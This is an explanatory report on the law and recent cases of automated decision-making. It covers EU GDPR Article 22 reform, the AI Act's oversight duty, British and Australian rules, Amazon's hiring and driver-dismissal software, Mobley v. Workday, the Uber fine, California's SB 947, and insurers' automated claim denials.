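European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that companies would find it easier to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract. Its *Assessment of the first draft* recommended leaving Article 22 alone. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* reports that the EU's data protection authorities also warned, in a joint opinion, that some of the package's proposed changes could reduce protection and create more legal uncertainty.

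For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. According to netzpolitik.org, they concluded that the new wording would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have made the decision instead.

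They are probably right about that argument, but it would not have settled the case. For three of the four drivers, the court had found that Uber had not heard them and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which would have left the third paragraph's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision in place. Daniel would have kept those rights too. The people with the most to lose were those dealing with organisations that could easily have had a person decide, such as a small employer with a dozen applicants.

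Another part of the package could affect Daniel more. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. People have to make such a request to get the explanation the court required in the Austrian case. A bank might therefore refuse to explain a decision to someone preparing to sue over it, who probably needs the explanation most. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec raise the same concern about workers gathering evidence for employment disputes.

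### What became of the proposal

The package needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. In February 2026 the Council's first draft compromise removed the change to Article 22. It also narrowed the new ground for refusing data requests to cases where the organisation could demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the compromise but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

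The change returned two months later in a weaker form. According to an explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new draft kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and moved the point about contracts into a recital. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts but don't bind them as articles do. Barczentewicz reports that the May draft kept this arrangement and gave the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, the job of writing guidelines on Article 22. He thinks this is the wrong outcome because it gives more power to the regulators whose interpretations the reform was meant to correct. But the governments' compromise is reasonable, because it discourages courts from reading "necessary" so strictly that the contract exception becomes useless, without giving companies a clause that would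 cover nearly any automated decision connected with a contract.

The governments had hoped to agree their position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that they took it off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. They reached agreement on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. In Parliament, two committees published a joint draft in June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

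Parliament must adopt its own position before the two institutions can negotiate, and it had not done so by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The original Article 22 therefore remains in force in December 2026, and any new wording is unlikely to apply before 2027.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

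The GDPR gives people rights they can use against a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, selects job applicants, marks students or helps to decide who qualifies for public benefits. Most of the systems that went wrong in earlier European scandals would fall within these categories or close to them. But the Act covers only AI, so a scorecard with points set by hand may fall outside it even if it leads to as many refusals.

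Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division of duties is sensible because a bank can't easily add a missing override button, and the software's seller can't give a junior clerk at the bank the authority to use one.

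The duty is to make oversight possible, and it doesn't require a person to review every loan. It also isn't clear that knowing about automation bias protects anyone from it. A tired reviewer with 200 files to clear may know about the bias and still accept nearly everything the system recommends.

Under the Act, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is wider than the GDPR's in one way, because it applies even if an employee made the final decision. It would therefore help applicants whom the word "solely" excludes from Article 22.

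Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This part of the Omnibus moved much faster than the changes to the GDPR and was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Duties for systems used in areas such as credit and recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Companies can't reasonably follow standards that don't exist, but they have known since 2024 that people would have to oversee these systems, and they could have started training reviewers without the standards.

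### Britain permits first and adds safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. A British organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision entirely by computer. With a few limits, it can use any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Restrictions like the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

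The organisation must still tell people about significant decisions it has made about them automatically, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. For a loan applicant this is close to what Article 22 offers, since an EU bank would usually rely on the contract exception. The difference is greater where no contract is involved, or where a company would struggle to show that automation was necessary. The EU requires a company to justify removing people from the decision, while a British company can remove them and provide human intervention after someone complains, which helps only those who know they can complain and have the time.

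Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. This could give organisations a clear standard, but a government under pressure from business could set it low. British courts may take account of the Schufa and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after Britain left the EU's legal system. A British credit agency therefore has more room to argue that it only supplies a number.

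### Australia requires a line in the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must list the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved.

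The duty covers more systems than Article 22 because it includes programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person then makes. An organisation can't avoid it by having an employee click a button to approve the result. But the organisation doesn't have to tell people when a program was used in their case, explain the result, or have a person reconsider it. A government review published in 2023 had proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendment left it out.

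The policies may be more useful to journalists and regulators than to Daniel. Together they could form a rough public register of which banks, insurers and agencies use automated decisions, which most other countries lack. This depends on how specifically lawyers word them, since a line such as "We may use automated tools to assess applications" would reveal little.

This disclosure rule would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Recipients already knew that the government was demanding money from them. They needed a way to make officials justify the calculation, which a sentence in a privacy policy would not have given them.

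### Daniel's refusal under each set of rules

Besides data protection law, credit rules would also help Daniel. The EU's new consumer credit directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives a borrower the right to an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment uses automated processing, even in part. Australia's credit reporting rules require a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to say so and name the agency. The table includes these rights and assumes that Daniel lives in the country concerned.

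| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bank refuse him with no person involved? | Yes, if an exception applies, most likely the contract | Yes, with safeguards | Yes |
| Can he demand that a person reconsider? | Yes | Yes | Not under privacy law |
| Can he demand an explanation of the score? | Yes, from the agency if the bank draws strongly on the score | Yes, if the bank or agency made an automated decision, though the agency may deny it made one | No general right to one |
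| Can he see and correct the agency's record? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all three places, Daniel can have the phone bill removed from his credit record, because the right to correct a wrong record doesn't depend on how the bank made its decision. In the EU, a good explanation would identify the bill. In Australia, the refusal notice would refer him to the agency, and he would have to find the mistake in his credit report himself. Once the agency removes the bill, his score rises to 610 and the bank's program accepts him.

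If the bill really is Daniel's, his rights help him much less. An EU bank must explain its decision and reconsider it, but it can still refuse him, and no privacy law sets how heavily a €90 debt should count. Rules against discrimination might help if the score treats some group unfairly, though he would need data on many other applicants to prove it.

Regulators can get that data without waiting for a complaint. Each year the EDPB chooses a subject for national authorities to examine together, and for 2027 it has chosen automated recruitment. This is a sensible choice because rejected job applicants often don't know that software was involved, and those who have suspicions may not want to start a dispute with a company they still hope to work for.

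## Software that hires and fires, 2018 to 2026

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. According to one person who knew the project, managers wanted to put in 100 CVs, get back the best five and hire those people. Dastin (2018) based his Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, on interviews with five unnamed people, who said that by 2015 Amazon had found the software was marking women down for technical jobs.

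The team had built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms and gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing computer code. They favoured applicants who used verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and applicants who had attended either of two women's colleges.

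Having mostly male applicants doesn't by itself produce this result. Suppose a company receives 9,000 CVs from men and 1,000 from women, and hires 5% of each. The word "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired. If the company hired 5% of the men but only 3% of the women, applicants with the word on their CVs would be 40% less likely to be hired than men, and the model would lower their scores even though nobody had entered their sex. A model that scores applicants by how closely they resemble current engineers could favour men's wording even if past hiring had been fair. Amazon's former insiders did not explain which of these its models did.

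Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure other words wouldn't have the same effect. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias was only one reason. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, so it would have been useless even if it had treated men and women alike. Retellings tend to leave out this second reason. A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), mentions only the exclusion of women.

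Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on the rankings alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since a recruiter who calls the people at the top of a list may never evaluate the rest. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool, but a woman who lost one because of it could not have known. Amazon deserves some credit for testing its software and abandoning it.

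Other employers bought hiring software that outsiders could not easily test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who got consistently high scores from one hiring tool by answering its question with an irrelevant Wikipedia article, read aloud in German. Her test suggests that the tool's scores depended little on whether people had answered the question, though one person's test can't measure a product's accuracy across thousands of applicants.

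### Delivery drivers dismissed by email

Amazon relied more fully on software to manage its Flex drivers, independent contractors who deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes how the software tracked whether drivers reached the depot on time, finished within a set period and followed customers' instructions. Each driver had a rating of Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. The software decided which drivers to give more routes and which to dismiss, with little human involvement.

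Stephen Normandin, 63, had delivered parcels in Phoenix for almost four years. In the summer of 2020 Amazon began sending him to apartment buildings before dawn, when the gates were locked and the office where he was supposed to leave parcels was closed. Amazon's software could record that he hadn't delivered the parcels, but not that the gates were locked. Another time a parcel locker would not open, and after half an hour on the phone he had to take the parcels back. His rating fell and took six weeks to recover. On 2 October an automated email told him that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that he could no longer work.

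He had ten days to appeal. He received the same reply twice under two different names, and after 26 days a final message rejected his appeal without mentioning the gates or the locker. Neddra Lira, a driver in Texas, got an email on 1 October calling her one of Amazon's best delivery partners and another the next day dismissing her. She never learned the specific reason. She stopped paying her mortgage, and two days after Christmas she lost her car, with her children's presents inside. Getting it back cost $2,800.

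Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had expected such mistakes and had decided that trusting the software was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful dismissals, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. A former support worker said that dozens of part-time seasonal staff with little training handled the problems of millions of drivers. Drivers could pay $200 to take a dispute to arbitration, but few did.

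Amazon's spokeswoman, Kate Kudrna, called the complaints anecdotal and said they did not reflect the experience of the vast majority of drivers. She said the company investigated every appeal. The reporters had interviewed only 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had dismissed them wrongly, but Amazon's statement included no figures for dismissals or successful appeals.

Amazon did correct some errors. An early version of the software allowed drivers too little time to reach the depot, and the designers fixed this after ratings fell across the workforce. A fault that affects nearly everyone shows up in a company's averages, but Amazon could learn about a locked gate at one building only if someone read the driver's appeal. Because the appeals process was hurried, Amazon was least likely to notice the individual mistakes that the process was supposed to catch.

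### Mobley v. Workday

Amazon built its own software, but most employers buy theirs. Workday, a Californian company, sells personnel software that many employers use to receive and sort job applications. Workday processed almost one million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that had turned him down. He and others who have joined the case allege that Workday's AI tools unfairly screened them out.

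The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She allowed the claims based on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, regardless of intent. The rule suits cases about software because a programmer who never thought about older applicants may still have built a program that rejects them more often.

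American laws against job discrimination are aimed mainly at employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so his lawyers argued that it had acted as the employers' agent. If employers hand their traditional job of sorting applications to another company, they argued, that company is acting for them and must obey the same law. The law firm Akin Gump explains that the court found this plausible because Workday's customers might have delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The degree of automation was important to the ruling. A company whose software only stores applications would be much harder to call an agent than one whose software rejects people before a recruiter reads their applications.

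Workday denies the allegations. It told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that the software looks at qualifications, not traits such as race or age. The last point is a weak defence against disparate impact, because Amsterdam's welfare model did not use nationality and still flagged foreign applicants more often. The argument about control is stronger. If recruiters consider each application themselves, Workday is selling decision support and the agent theory may fail.

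One practical advantage of holding vendors liable is that a vendor can compare results across thousands of employers and correct a fault for all of them, while an employer sees only its own applicants, perhaps too few to reveal a pattern. Vendor liability would also weaken what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. But a vendor might have to pay for requirements that an employer chose, such as a demand for recent graduates. Courts could address this by asking who set the requirement, and an employer should still answer for software it decided to use.

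In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people can join by opting in. The proposed group was people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Lin thought the question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants had the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that she left Workday free to argue later that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective action.

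Several of the later rulings have also gone against Workday. It argued that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by applicants, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had read the law that way, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026. On 22 June she let claims under California's discrimination law continue but granted other parts of Workday's request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the applicants had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. In the latest reported ruling, on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March decision before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

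Workday won an important point on 1 June, when the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data. The rule has a decent reason behind it, since companies may avoid testing their products if their lawyers' work can be used against them. But Workday also tells the public that it tests rigorously to confirm that its tools do not harm protected groups. The applicants cannot check that claim against the test data and will need to find any disparity in other records.

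These rulings decide less than some headlines suggest. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". At that stage a judge asks only whether the applicants would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone, or that Workday was its customers' agent.

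In September 2026 the applicants asked for a class action covering age, sex, disability and race. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that they named three Workday products, HiredScore Spotlight, Fetch and Candidate Skills Match, and argued that the company used the same screening design across its customers. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the existing collective. Workday says the applicants can't show that the tools were used against them in the same way, according to *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

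The answer could decide the case in practice. If one hospital automatically rejects everyone with a low grade and another has a recruiter read every application, the same grade does far more harm at the first. But few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone over a statistical pattern, and they would have trouble proving one from a single rejection. The federal government is also less likely to sue for them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

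### The French drivers' complaint against Uber

Workers in Europe can complain to a regulator with the power to demand a company's records, though the process can take years. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the case passed to the AP, the Dutch authority that had investigated the childcare benefit scandal. The AP opened an investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

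The decision concerned two automatic processes that Uber used between 2018 and 2022. One suspended a driver's account when it detected signs of fraud. Reuters reports that these signs included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. The other could suspend a driver temporarily for low customer ratings, or remove the driver permanently if the ratings stayed low.

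The AP found that nobody at Uber had taken part in either kind of decision. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" and says the decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn through the app while their accounts were blocked. The decisions therefore fell under Article 22. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made them. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to the AP, Uber has since stopped the practice.

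On 21 August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the second largest fine under the GDPR. This was 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate, that its policies include human review and that drivers can dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed those accounts before any permanent deactivation. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation over low ratings, which contradicts the AP. It said few drivers were affected, since in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe because of their ratings.

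The count of 126 drivers covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. Dividing the fine by 126 therefore gives too high a figure per driver, about €6.5 million. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the fine is proportionate. European law ties the maximum fine to turnover because a fine based only on the harm to a few hundred drivers might not deter a company of Uber's size.

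To assess Uber's denial about permanent deactivation, the appeal court may have to determine what the company's employees did before an account was closed. A policy that provides for human review is not enough to show that a review took place. In the earlier Dutch case about four drivers, Uber's evidence of human review was insufficient for three of them.

The best argument for automation is that suspected fraud can require a fast response. If someone has taken over a driver's account and is charging passengers for invented trips, Uber needs to act within minutes, as a bank does when it blocks a stolen card. That doesn't justify leaving the account blocked until the driver manages to reach someone, and a detour that looks suspicious may only mean that the road was closed. A prompt check after the suspension would solve much of the problem, although Verdier's statement asks for the check to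 come first.

Low ratings, by contrast, build up over many trips, so a person has plenty of time to read the complaints and hear from the driver before taking away their income. If 126 is the right figure for 2021, Uber would have had to review about two or three cases a week across Europe, and so small a number weakens the excuse for not having someone look at them.

The drivers' complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over the information Uber gave drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge, so Uber could end up paying much less. The fine will not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class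 action to seek compensation.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

In September 2025, California lawmakers passed Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. In most cases, employers would have had to tell workers before using the software.

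The unions argued that people should not lose their livelihoods to a machine that no one supervises. BenefitsPRO (2025) quoted Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, as saying that "bosses should have souls." Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote the bill, pointed to more than 550 "bossware" products for monitoring and managing workers, and said some had led employers to dismiss people by mistake. The number of products is not a measure of how often that happens. Still, the Flex drivers' experience shows how an employer can decide to accept mistakes that mostly hurt other people.

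Employers objected to the bill's breadth. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, criticised its "sweeping approach" and said that business leaders would work on something more targeted (CalChamber (2025)). Steven Choi, a Republican senator, complained in *Veto Request* (Choi (2025)) that the bill regulated low-risk software and decisions in which people were already involved. He also thought it unfair that unions could waive the bill's rules in their own contracts.

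Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern, but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". HR Dive reported that he also worried about employers losing a useful way to reward good workers, and expected rules from the state's privacy agency to cover part of the problem. His complaint about notices was reasonable, because a worker who gets a notice about every scheduling program will probably stop reading them, including the one about the program that could get her dismissed.

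McNerney returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to software that uses statistics, data analysis or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that helps or replaces human judgment in decisions that materially affect people. The employer's duties depend on how much it relies on the software, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

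- An employer may not rely solely on the software to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies primarily on it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
- The employer must then give the employee a separate written notice in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, name someone to contact, and state that the employer may not retaliate.
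- The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the software used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that marks an employee as chronically absent based on her timecards. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's result to dismiss her.

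The example works because the reviewer looked beyond the timecards. The law allows reviewers to use personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews, but it also allows them to use the data that produced the score. A reviewer who only rechecked the timecards would find that the employee had been absent and might confirm the mistake. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but the final text doesn't require it. A June 2026 version required an "independent investigation", which would have given more protection. Even that would depend on reviewers being willing to disagree with software, which experiments on human review have tested.

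The law also does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer might avoid the duties to corroborate and give notice by claiming that a score was one consideration among several. The Schufa ruling left European lenders with a similar opening. California's law partly closes it by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown in a case that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But an employee who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved, and so may never start a case.

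The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful investigation costs, though courts can also award punitive damages. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, so enforcement will depend heavily on how many cases officials have the time and inclination to take up.

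Choi's complaint about unions is weaker against the new law. A union contract can still waive the law, but only if it does so explicitly and also protects workers from management by algorithm. A union might well negotiate terms that suit its members better than a general rule.

Lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped deactivation from the decisions that require corroboration. These changes made the bill easier for business to accept, but they excluded many of the people whose jobs depend most on software. The vetoed bill would have covered both Normandin and Mobley. Under SB 947, Normandin, as an independent contractor, would have no protection if Amazon dismissed him by email today, and Mobley would have none because the law doesn't cover hiring.

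## Health insurers and automated denials, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, a health insurer can refuse to pay for care at two points. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In claims review, the insurer decides after the treatment whether to pay the bill, and if it refuses, the patient may owe the money. Insurers often refuse on the ground that the care is not "medically necessary". That is a medical judgment, so many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the case before the insurer refuses.

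Many working-age Americans get private insurance through an employer. Medicare, a federal programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays the bills and seldom requires prior authorisation. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide coverage, and nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports that 69% of insured adults consider prior authorisation a burden. But some treatments are useless or harmful, and insurers have few other ways to avoid paying for them.

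### How Cigna's doctors refused claims in batches

In the autumn of 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill and sent him a letter with the signature of one of its doctors. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the Cigna doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

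Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A medical bill carries one code for the test or procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna had a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each procedure. If the list accepted a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for bone pain, the software would mark a bill pairing the test with bone pain for refusal and send it to a company doctor along with many others. According to former employees, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it took ten seconds to do 50.

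Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A qualified doctor signed every refusal, but this was rubber-stamping, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

PxDx also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small bills. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, at a time when it was paying every claim for the test. Staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They also expected it to "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

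Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor turned him down because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Many patients would reasonably pay the $350 rather than go through such an appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, although a patient who has had to pay for one test may skip the next. The system may well have approved many claims quickly, and the reporters could not establish how many. But Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the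 spreadsheet that listed each doctor's PxDx cases, and former Cigna doctors said those cases were all refusals.

The list itself can reasonably be defended, because if a test never helps with a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file will add little. But Cigna could have told patients that it was applying a fixed rule, which they and their doctors could have disputed. Instead, it gave them a doctor's signature, which suggested that someone had considered their case.

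Two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, as The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let others continue.

### nH Predict and the date for going home

Elderly patients often spend a few weeks in a nursing home after a stroke or a fall, having therapy until they can manage at home. NaviHealth, which a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare bought in 2020, helped insurers decide how long to pay for that care. Its software, nH Predict, estimated what care each patient would need, and for how long, by comparing them with earlier patients who had similar diagnoses, ages and existing illnesses, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

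Such an estimate can help a family decide whether to prepare a bedroom for next week or next month. But if similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some probably needed 25, and the average can't identify which ones. The past stays may also have ended when an insurer stopped paying, in which case the estimate reflects how long insurers paid rather than how long patients took to recover.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for STAT, a health news site, in 2023. Their sources included internal messages and interviews with five former NaviHealth employees, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). They found that NaviHealth told care coordinators to time their reviews of patients' progress so that patients could leave on the exact date the software had projected. The target was to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, according to Public Citizen,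 a consumer group that has criticised the company. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average over many patients, it left staff little room to disagree with the projection. Kelly, in *News Briefs*, reports that staff who missed the targets faced disciplinary action.

In a statement published by Ross and Herman, NaviHealth said that its tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only guided families and carers on what help a patient might need. It said coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. This may be formally correct, since employees issued the refusals, but if a company punishes employees for departing from a prediction, the prediction largely determines what they decide. Such pressure is worse than automation bias, because a coordinator could see that the software was wrong and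 still have good reason to follow it.

Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's own circumstances. Insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay, but they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the parent company, in Minnesota. They alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials based on nH Predict, which news reports often described as a 90% error rate. The families also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

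If both figures are right, then for every 10,000 refusals, 20 patients appealed and 18 won. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were correct, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were, to 99.98%, if none were.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably below 90%. But the patients who most needed to stay may have been too ill to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends in a missing record, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The reversal rate is still concerning, because an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten should want to know how many of its other refusals were wrong.

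To measure how often insurers wrongly refuse care, independent doctors need to review a random sample of all refusals. Federal inspectors arranged such a review of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019, across the largest insurers, and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's rules. That figure isn't specific to nH Predict, but it is much better evidence than any figure based on appeals.

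Reversal figures were misleading in the Cigna case as well. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House of Representatives committee, wrote to Cigna about prior authorisation refusals, roughly 80% of which were overturned. ProPublica reported that she said only that the figures would be worrying if they were at all typical of Cigna's commercial plans.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the company had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. The insurance documents had promised that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so the case may depend on whether those staff or the nH Predict algorithm made them, which the ruling did not decide.

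### WISeR brings prior authorisation to traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must confirm every refusal.

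The government argues that Medicare wastes a lot of money on care that does patients little good. When it invited companies to apply, CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of American health spending. In one striking example, KFF found that spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mainly because the average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Federal inspectors had also found several cases of fraud. But prior authorisation doesn't lower prices. CMS separately set a fixed national price for skin substitutes from January 2026, which it expected to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. That removes much of the waste that WISeR could have prevented.

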